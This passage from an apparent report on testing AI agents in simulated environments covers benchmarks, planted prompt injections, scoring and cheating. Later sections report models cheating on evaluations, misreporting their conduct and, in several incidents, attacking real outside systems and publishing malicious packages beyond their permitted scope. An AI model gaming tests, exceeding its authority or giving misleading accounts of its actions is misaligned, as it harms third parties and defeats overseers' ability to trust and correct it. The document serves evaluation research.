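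*OSWorld 2.0* gives its simulated user a fixed set of facts for each task and restricts the user's answers to those facts, which makes it possible to test whether an agent asks for missing information. In a task about an official form, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. Only six of the 108 tasks test this ability. The simulated user also always replies and keeps to its facts, while a real customer may misremember a date or stop answering.

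The model that plays the user can affect the result. The official runs of *OSWorld 2.0* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the user for every agent. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tested a new harness on the same tasks, used the same configuration of Qwen 3.7-Plus for the agent, the user and part of the scoring. A model may understand its own phrasing better than a person's, and a misunderstanding shared by all three could go unnoticed. The two papers also used different simulated users, so a gap between their scores doesn't reflect only a difference between agents.

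### Tools imitated by a language model

ToolEmu uses GPT-4 to generate each tool's reply from a description of the tool and the record of the run so far, so it needs no servers or websites. Starting a new conversation resets the environment. The tools' state exists only in the record, so their replies can become inconsistent.

Li and colleagues cite ToolEmu's finding that even the safest agent tested in 2023 had tool-related failures in 23.9% of cases. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged. If the same share were valid for the safest agent, its rate of realistic failures would be about 16%, before counting any that the method missed. The published percentages aren't enough to tell whether the same share applies, so 23.9% is better read as the rate of flagged failures than as the rate of actual ones. Both figures describe models that are now obsolete.

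The constructions differ in where they put the invention, and so in the mistakes they are likely to produce.

| Construction | What is real | What is invented | Reset | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror dimension | The browser and the web addresses | The sites and their contents | The same clean state for every run | Sites that are too tidy or differ from the originals |
| WebArena | Open-source web software and sampled data | User accounts and histories | Scripts that restore the containers | Few kinds of site, ageing data, no CAPTCHAs |
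| OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 | The operating system and desktop programs | In 2.0, the web services, the user and many records | A saved starting state for each task | Shortcuts through the copied sites, changes on the open web |
| TheAgentCompany | Open-source office software | The firm, its files and its staff | Servers restored between tasks | Colleagues whose answers vary |
| ToolEmu | Only the agent | Every tool and all its data | A new conversation | Contradictory replies and impossible failures |

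ToolEmu would be a quick way to look for kinds of failure worth investigating in a refund agent, but showing that the agent keeps accounts correctly requires a real database.

### Planted risks and recorded calls

An ordinary simulated week at the shop may contain nothing dangerous, so testers plant risks. They might leave a fake password in a settings file to see whether the agent copies it into a message, or hide an instruction in a customer's email. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent did what the user asked but leaked a secret key by uploading a project to a code-hosting site with the key still in one of its files.

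Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that an agent reads. Because Google controls the server behind its synthetic sites, its engineers can place such instructions in a page's text, in images or in the labels meant for screen readers, at any step of a task. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026) reports that the engineers first selected each attack with an extra item in the web address. Models often detected it, so the engineers now send the selection in a part of the request outside the address. An automated system produces more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, compared with a few dozen by hand. Many variants of one idea may test only one weakness, so the count is a poor measure of how many kinds of attack an agent can resist.

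*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) takes its risks from real skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people publish for agents to use. The researchers used automatic filters and human review to select 263 risky skills from 175,891 in two public marketplaces. Of these, 139 are malicious, and agents should always refuse them. The other 124 can be safe if the user has clearly authorised what they do.

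Liu and colleagues pair each skill with a harmless request and an invented home directory containing correctly formatted false credentials. They replace outside services with mock tools, and commands that would act on the outside world with small programs called stubs. For example, if the agent runs a command to publish customer records, the stub logs the command and its details and returns a prepared reply without publishing anything. The testers then have evidence that the agent made the unsafe decision.

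Each task also has a safe way to finish. Without one, the test would measure only whether an agent gives up. Even the safest combinations of model and harness took unsafe actions in about 17% of cases, and the worst in about 53%.

When a stub records an agent's call and returns a prepared reply, the record shows that the agent attempted an action, but not that the action would have caused harm. The real service might have rejected the password or asked for confirmation. A stub that always reports success also gives the agent no reason to try a more drastic method. Stubs therefore work well for counting first unsafe actions but poorly for studying how an agent behaves after a refusal.

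### Screenshots instead of structured text

WebArena can present the same page as a screenshot, as its underlying code or as an accessibility tree, a compact outline of the page's text, links and buttons that screen readers also use. Every item in the outline has a number, so an agent adding a product to the cart chooses the number of the right button, and the click always lands on that button. An agent working from a screenshot has to find the button in the image and give its position. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can identify the right element and still fail because the position it gives is slightly off. Screen resolution and layout are therefore part of the test conditions.

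A simulated desktop keeps running while the model reasons, whereas a test that exchanges text can wait for the agent's reply. In a travel-booking task in *OSWorld 2.0*, an advertisement moves around the screen. The agent clicks where the close button was in the screenshot, but by then the advertisement has moved. People close it easily. Only 11.1% of the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour were also easy for agents, which *OSWorld 2.0* attributes mainly to demands on timing and visual checking.

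Planted risks have to appear in inputs the agent can perceive. An agent that reads the accessibility tree will receive a hostile instruction placed in a screen-reader label, but an agent that sees only screenshots will not. If the second agent doesn't follow the instruction, that isn't evidence that it can resist one.

Testers also have to decide whether a screen-based agent may bypass the screen. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 used code, files and direct connections between programs for 78% of its activity, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its activity about equally between these and the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* gives its agent a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard. Allowing these other methods is reasonable when testing whether an agent can finish office work, but it is a poor way to learn whether the agent could operate an old insurance system that has only a screen.

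### A cyber range as a simulated world

A cyber range needs a whole organisation's network. Its builders connect several machines, create employee accounts with different permissions, and add files, passwords and security flaws. The operating systems and network software can be real, while the company and its mistakes are invented. The parts must fit together, because an attacker uses information found on one machine to reach the next.

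UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from surveying the network to taking control of it. Separate hacking exercises can't measure an agent's ability to carry out the whole attack. An agent that succeeded at each step 95% of the time and couldn't retry would complete all 32 in only about 19% of runs. Real agents can retry, but they also have to remember what they found hours earlier and recognise which discoveries matter.

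Resetting a range means restoring all its machines together. Otherwise, a password that an agent changed on one server could lock the next agent out of another server, even a freshly restored one.

Range builders have to leave at least one complete path to the goal so that the range can be finished, but a well-kept real network may have no such path. The Last Ones also has no active defenders, who might notice an intruder partway through and disconnect the compromised machine. An agent that completes it has shown that it can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network. Showing that it could do so unnoticed would require a range with working alarms and active defenders, either human or convincingly simulated.

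## Scoring what the agent did

When a run ends, testers have a transcript and an environment that the agent has changed. They can score the run by checking the final state of the environment, checking the steps the agent took, or asking a person or another model to judge the work.

### One refund, three checks

Suppose the broken kettle cost $40 and the shop requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund. To enforce this, the refund tool works only when a field in the order record reads "verified". In one run, the agent asks the customer for the postcode on the order, gets the right answer, fills in the field and issues the refund. In another, the agent fills in the field without asking the customer anything and issues the refund. Both runs leave the database in the same state, with the identity marked as verified, $40 refunded and the complaint closed.

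A state check compares the final database with the expected one, so both runs pass. It is repeatable, takes few resources to run, and accepts any sequence of actions that produces the right result. A step check searches the transcript for a question to the customer and a matching answer before the refund, so the second run fails. But a step check that requires one exact sequence of calls would also fail an agent that confirmed the customer's identity by another permitted method. Testers can avoid this by specifying only what must and must not happen.

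Other questions need judgement, such as whether the agent's message to the customer was clear and appropriate. For these, *OSWorld 2.0* uses a language model with a checklist of yes-or-no items instead of asking it for an overall grade. The builders tested each judging prompt on correct results and on wrong results that looked similar. The model's judgements make up 11.53% of the total score and at most half the score for any task.

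*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a right result reached by a forbidden route a "corrupt success". It examines τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks scored from the state of a database. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), *Beyond Task Completion* found procedural violations in 27–78% of reported successes. The violations range from bypassing authorisation to telling a customer the wrong policy, so they aren't equally serious. The second paper studies the opposite error, false reports of success, which a state check catches.

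### Errors in the scorer

State checks can also reject correct work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all the runs the models disagreed on. The auditors found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had completed the task, and in 4.7% the task was broken.

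The error rate varied with the scoring method. On WebArena, whose scorer matches answers against expected text, 5 of 23 failures were scored wrongly. In one, the agent had correctly listed the book recommendations the task asked for. The auditors found no errors in 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks records in business software. These samples are small, and the 95% interval for the overall error rate runs from about 10% to 22%. The auditors looked only at failures, so their result doesn't show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall, since corrupt successes raise scores.

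*OSWorld 2.0* looks for both kinds of error. It gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A scorer that checks only the places along the route would also accept a driving route.

### The international joint exercise

In 2025, nine members of NAAIMES, the international network of government testers, ran a joint exercise on how to test agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on hacking. The other participants were Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea. The report identifies the models only by letters.

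In Singapore's strand, Model A (larger, with private weights) and Model B (smaller, with published weights) attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The models used only mock tools. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Some hid a hostile instruction in material the agent had to read. Others were harmless but vague, such as a request to send information to a person whose name matched several contacts. Human annotators marked each run as a pass or a fail, and Models C and D judged the same runs.

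Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average and Model B about 23%. These figures mix safety with competence, because agents could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures. The testers found no consistent pattern across languages. They ran each model only once per language, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

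The judging models often disagreed with the human annotators. AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, reports average disagreement of about 23% for Model C and 28% for Model D. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the annotators. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification. The annotators failed them for partial compliance, while some judging models passed them because the task was unfinished. In Mandarin Chinese, both models were stricter than the annotators.

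The direction of these errors matters as much as their number. If every disagreement were a run that Model C passed but should have failed, the model would overstate a pass rate by 23 points. If the errors were balanced, the pass rate would be right even though many individual verdicts were wrong. The human verdicts weren't perfect either, since annotators sometimes disagreed about the same run. One borderline question was whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it.

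The testers' first judging prompt described only failures, and some successful runs were flagged as failures, so they rewrote it to define passes as well. Their mock GitHub search tool didn't support the site's usual search syntax, so agents that used that syntax got errors. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how to score ambiguous tasks and reporting a pass rate for each kind of risk, because an overall rate is hard to interpret.

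In the hacking strand, testers ran Models E and F on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 exercises, with ten attempts at each exercise. They then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success most. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, partly because agents found simple substitutes, such as running Python from the command line. Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit barely increased its successes.

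Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. According to the full report, Model E did worse as temperature rose, but AISI's summary attributes the decline to Model F. In the detailed results, Model E's average InterCode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings, which supports the full report. AISI advises trying a range of settings on a few tasks for each model before running the full test.

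### One success or success every time

Both hacking models were erratic. Model E solved 39 of the 79 InterCode exercises on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 45. A single attempt at such an exercise says little, so testers combine several attempts in one of two ways. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

- the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, often called pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*;
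- the chance of success on all *k* attempts, often called pass^*k*, is *p*^*k*.

With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 8, an agent has a 0.99999999 chance of succeeding at least once, but its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

Pass@*k* suits work where failed attempts matter little and someone can recognise a success. It also suits tests of dangerous hacking ability, because an attacker can keep trying. Pass^*k* suits the refund agent, which gets one attempt with each customer. If the shop receives eight complaints a day, an agent with a 90% success rate will mishandle at least one on more than half of days.

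Testers need to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average them, because the average success rate across a benchmark isn't enough to calculate either. For example, if an agent always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the other 10%, its average success rate, pass@8 and pass^8 are all 0.9, since repeating a task never changes the result.

Estimating pass^8, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of eight attempts at a task, requires many attempts per task. If an agent succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, only 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight attempts contain no failure, so the estimate is 0.20. If the failed attempt had succeeded, the estimate would have been 1. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in their success rates stopped falling much after five attempts, but those rates were averages across a whole benchmark.

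### Full and partial completion

A long task can end nearly finished, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't show. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes as weighted. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve by exploring new environments, sets out the two resulting measures. If *sᵢ* is the score on task *i*, from 0 to 1, and there are *N* tasks, then

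partial score = 100 × (Σ *sᵢ*) / *N*

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with *sᵢ* = 1) / *N*.

Suppose an expense-claim task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent passes all but the last, which is to submit the form. It earns a partial score of 96% but no credit for full completion, and the employee isn't reimbursed.

In the first published results, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. Opus finished more than one and a half times as many tasks, but its partial score was only about five points higher. Partial scores are useful to developers because they show progress on tasks that no agent can finish. None of the models that the builders compared by task length completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes. Someone deciding whether to hand work to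 an agent needs to know its full completion rate and which checkpoints it tends to miss.

Later figures are higher but hard to compare, because they come from different models and often from different tests. The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 with 44.3% full completion and a partial score of 77.7%. A second entry for the same model at the same reasoning effort has 31.4% and 68.3%. The benchmark tracker Steel.dev lists a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI measured on the offline subset of the tasks. According to *RSIAgent*, that subset contains 82 of the 108 tasks. Anthropic's 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 is also a partial score, from a run with modified tasks and grading. Astra's 72.6% and Opus 4.8's 20.6% therefore differ in measure and set of tasks as well as in model.

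### Cheating

An agent can also earn a high score by exploiting the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by an unintended shortcut. The term doesn't imply an intention to deceive. In AISI's hacking exercises, the agent has to find a hidden string of characters. Some agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer.

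AISI used a language model to search the transcripts for cheating. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. All five models attempted to cheat, unprompted, in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.4 rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, with a standard error of about 1.6 points if the runs were independent. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat.

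When asked about their conduct, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of its cases. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

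CAISI counted successful cheating instead of attempts, so its rates aren't comparable with AISI's. It distinguishes solution contamination, as when agents found Cybench answers online, from grader gaming, where an agent exploits a gap in the scoring. At least 0.3% of its Cybench transcripts contained a contaminated success. In at least 4.8% of transcripts from its internal version of CVE-Bench, the agent succeeded by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Restricting internet access would help with contamination, but addressing grader gaming requires a better scorer and clearer rules in the task.

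Once testers find cheating, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose ten runs consist of four honest successes, two honest failures and four runs with cheating. The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those runs are excluded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. METR (2026) faced this choice in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

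| How testers count cheating | Success rate in the ten-run example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard rule | 4 of 10 (40%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 4 of 6 (67%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 8 of 10 (80%) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring how often the agent completes work within the rules. But it can understate ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the agent with a skill the task wasn't designed to measure. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the interval very wide.

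METR relied on other evidence to conclude that the model's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models. That evidence included benchmark scores from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Tasks that nobody can complete

An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so an honest agent that reports the problem fails. Impossible tasks therefore lower the highest score an honest agent can get. They can also lead agents to take harmful actions outside the task's scope.

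The faults are often mundane. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In the joint exercise, an InterCode prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The search was crude, and Seah and colleagues think a more capable agent could have worked around many of the faults, so these percentages don't show how many failures the faults caused.

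*OSWorld 2.0* checks each task in three stages. First, a coding agent writes tests for the scoring rules. Two people then independently complete the task to check that the instructions are sufficient and that the scorer accepts a correct result. Finally, several leading agents attempt it, which can reveal valid solutions the task's builders hadn't considered. The builders revise tasks that fail these checks and remove any that remain impossible or ambiguous.

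The people checking a task need the same environment as the agent. Both models in the joint exercise failed one InterCode task on all ten attempts. A tester could open the required file in an ordinary web browser, but the agent's machine couldn't find the web address. If every agent fails a task on every attempt, it is worth checking that the task can be done in the agent's environment before treating it as difficult.

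Testers can also use impossible tasks deliberately, as long as they don't score them by completion. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. In OpenAI's own measurements, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. An agent passes this test if it stops and reports that the task can't be done, though the same run would fail under an ordinary completion score.

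## How far simulated results hold in live use

A refund agent can pass every test in a copied mailbox and still fail with real customers. The copy may lack something important, such as customers who argue with a decision, or the agent may behave differently because it believes it is being tested. Testers need to know which problem they have. They can address the first by adding argumentative customers to the simulation, but more detail helps with the second only if it changes the agent's belief.

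### Comparing like tasks

Published scores seldom compare one agent's performance on the same tasks on copied and live websites, which makes it hard to measure what a copy lacks. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that the agent in its Operator product completed 58% of the tasks on WebArena's copied sites and 87% of those on WebVoyager's live ones. On Online-Mind2Web, a newer set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, Operator completed about 61%. Its scores on the two live benchmarks therefore differ by 26 points, nearly as much as the 29 points between WebArena and WebVoyager. Differences in task difficulty and scoring strictness could account for that entire 29-point gap, so it doesn't show that live sites are easier than copies.

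Zhu and colleagues describe two benchmarks that differ in where agents search. In BrowseComp, a set of search questions, agents use the live web, so results depend on the search service and the date. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of checked documents, which makes a wrong answer easier to trace to the agent. Zhu and colleagues liken such controlled tests to a wind tunnel, where engineers can compare two wings fairly but learn only how they perform under the tunnel's conditions. To find out whether a controlled result holds in live use, testers would have to run the same agent on the live web, on a snapshot of it and on snapshots from other dates, and declare those conditions in advance.

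Agents have run small businesses both in simulation and in live use, so the results can be compared over a whole job. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock by email and setting prices. In the first published results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, while one person who tried the same task finished with $844. In Project Vend that spring, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and the shop lost money.

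Real customers sent the agent messages that talked it into giving discounts and stocking metal cubes, which it sold below cost. The simulation could not have exposed this weakness, because its customers bought according to a formula that took account of the price, the season and the day of the week. The size of the gap between simulated and live results is much less certain, because the model, tools and instructions all differed, there was only one real shop, and its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the agent's limits. Newer models and better tools later made the shop mostly profitable.

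### Realism and unsafe behaviour

Li and colleagues conclude from their catalogue of 40 agent-safety benchmarks that an environment's fidelity systematically affects how safe agents appear in it. If they mean that more realistic benchmarks find more unsafe behaviour, the catalogue is weak evidence for it, because most of the benchmarks have the same level of fidelity and they measure different things. For example, GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks that users requested in AgentHarm, which uses mock tools. That is at least twice the rate of flagged failures for the safest agent in ToolEmu, which is less realistic. But AgentHarm measures obedience to harmful requests, while ToolEmu measures accidents during harmless ones, so realism may not explain any of the difference.

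Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks covering three kinds of risk. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the experiment provides no evidence that models that rank as safe on one benchmark will do so on another. This is a good reason not to predict live safety from a single benchmark. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the benchmarks also differ in their risks and scoring.

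A more realistic test environment could raise the rate at which agents do harm, because it contains more things to damage, or lower it, because agents may be more careful when the environment is convincing. Separating these effects requires an experiment that keeps the task and the scorer fixed and changes only how real the environment appears.

### When an agent believes it is in a test

Test awareness is an agent's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Agents often have plenty of clues. In AISI's study of April 2026, OpenClaw worked out from inside its sandbox which institute was running it. A few days later, AISI published work on how environmental factors affect behaviour, aimed at learning when and why models act against users' intentions.

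Anthropic measured how closely harmful conduct goes with a model's belief that its situation is fake. It built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious software package or breaking into an outside system. Across 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took such an action in 82%, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 usually took the whole environment to be simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the infrastructure was real and took the people it met for bots or actors.

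If *b* is the chance that an agent takes its surroundings for fake, *h*₁ its rate of harm when it does and *h*₀ its rate when it doesn't, then its overall rate of harm is

*h* = *b* *h*₁ + (1 − *b*) *h*₀.

Suppose an agent believes it is in a simulation in 90% of test runs, does harm in a third of those, and never does harm otherwise. Its harm rate in testing is 30%. If it held that belief in only 3% of live runs, its live harm rate would be 1%. Anthropic's results seem to support this reassuring calculation, because the harm rate was apparently zero in runs without that belief.

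The calculation assumes that agents on real systems will rarely believe they are in a simulation, and that this belief causes the harm, so an agent that loses it will stop. The absolute rates also call for caution, because the software that ran the exercise actively tried to provoke misconduct and a model that called the environment fake was correct.

### Four incidents on the real internet

Both assumptions failed in 2026. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had built all the tests. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The seven runs involved lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that ship with Anthropic's products.

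| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | A simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | A sealed replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Downloaded a company's user records and altered some | A real company taking part in the exercise |
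| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's details | Machines belonging to the exercise |

On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude attacked real targets, apparently because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, after a longer investigation and a transcript search that found the fourth incident. It now attributes the conduct to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

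Mythos 5 is the most serious case. Fifteen outside machines, all probably belonging to security companies that scan new software, installed its package. The investigators showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way in the original run.

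That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fresh copies saw each result without the preceding context, including the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. An agent can reasonably give such a statement some weight. If it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and each clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven independent clues would make the real internet the more likely explanation. The belief should not have lasted through a run of nearly 1,900 actions unless the model thought an elaborate enough simulation would produce the same clues. Mythos 5 often reasoned this way. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

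Experiments that changed what the model saw give stronger evidence. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the earlier messages to make the surroundings look more real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Reducing this model's stated belief that the setting was simulated therefore did not reduce the behavior. The model stopped publishing by the original route only when told unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, and even then it searched for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

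Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A scope rule given at the start of a day-long test may therefore have little effect by the end.

The internal research model did investigate. After the evaluation automatically shut down its target at 24 hours, the model spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It reached the wrong answer, as it did in 75% of replays of that period. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of cases. With a fictitious name, it never did. Realism made this model slightly more careful, contrary to the idea that realistic tests always bring out more unsafe behaviour.

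Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Adding a domain record that showed a long-established business barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's site, from 69% of replays to 67%. A notice on the site that access wasn't permitted reduced the figure to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A more convincing simulation would not have addressed the cause, because the model was mistaken about having permission, not about whether it was in a simulation.

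The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times during the run, but the command didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model never described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, and it raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of that reasoning. Giving agents a working way to stop seems to help. When Anthropic offered the internal research model a way to stop and promised no penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

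### What remains in dispute about the models' beliefs

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how far to trust its account of its reasoning. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often when told its answer was a private note (27% against 13%), which suggests its other answers were not simply reports of what it believed. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words detected signals that the environment was real in 19% of the actions where its reasoning described the environment as simulated. But these tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

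Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming they are in one when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training runs, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website was fake. A habit formed in simulations could carry over to live environments, where the same excuse would be false. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and such excuses became rarer as training went on.

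The company is investigating its own models, but it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent inquiry. According to a technical report quoted by Willison, it is also uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people in AISI's live incident in July.

### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they get from someone else. On 28 September, AISI published a test of how often OpenAI's models carry out such attacks when nobody has asked them to and the targets are out of scope. Everything the agents could reach was simulated, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

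OpenAI's own evaluations rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol and did better in its scope test, which uses difficult or impossible tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less favourable independent findings. The accompanying system card, which documents the model's testing, does describe evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source software maintainers and created fake identities.

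Both sets of results can be correct, because an agent might respect a boundary stated in its instructions and still attack a third party when the boundary is vague. Rates for Sol alone range from 6.3% in AISI's supply-chain test to 48% in OpenAI's scope test. The two tests measured different acts under different conditions, so neither percentage is the model's general rate of misconduct.

AISI's 29.2% result shows that Astra will sometimes complete such an attack unprompted. The comparison with Sol is also informative for that environment. Neither result gives a live rate, which also depends on how often the opportunity arises. Nobody has measured that frequency, but if a hypothetical one in 10,000 live jobs presented a similar opportunity and Astra behaved as it did in the simulation, a million jobs would produce about 29 attacks. The live rate is also uncertain because an agent that recognised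 AISI's simulation might act more freely there than on real systems.

A simulated rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. In Anthropic's simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models tested attacked the simulated company. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tests did so in 38% of runs. The 38% rate shows that the environment can bring out the behaviour in a model inclined to it, which makes the zero more informative. But the imitation used deliberately simple weaknesses, whereas OpenAI's agents had found previously unknown ones. The imitation's prompt also said that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count.

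### Capping a claim at its weakest evidence

Singh and colleagues offer a rule for deciding how much a test result can support. Reviewers list every kind of evidence whose failure would by itself defeat the claim, and grade each as absent, weak, moderate or strong. If *D* is the claim, Rel(*D*) the list and *e*(*d*) the grade of item *d*, the highest grade the claim can have is

L(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over every *d* in Rel(*D*).

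An item with too little public evidence to grade counts as absent.

In one of their worked examples, an agent does well on copied websites and mock tools, and its testers then claim it is safe to use on real accounts. The refund agent closely resembles this example.

| Evidence the claim needs | Grade | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Full records of what the agent did | Strong | |
| The ability to rerun the test | Strong | |
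| Tests with hostile instructions | Weak | Attacks hidden in customers' messages and photographs |
| A match between simulated and real consequences | Weak | Comparison with real payments, including delays and reversals |
| Limits on the agent's authority over real accounts | Absent | Tests of the refund cap on the real payment system |

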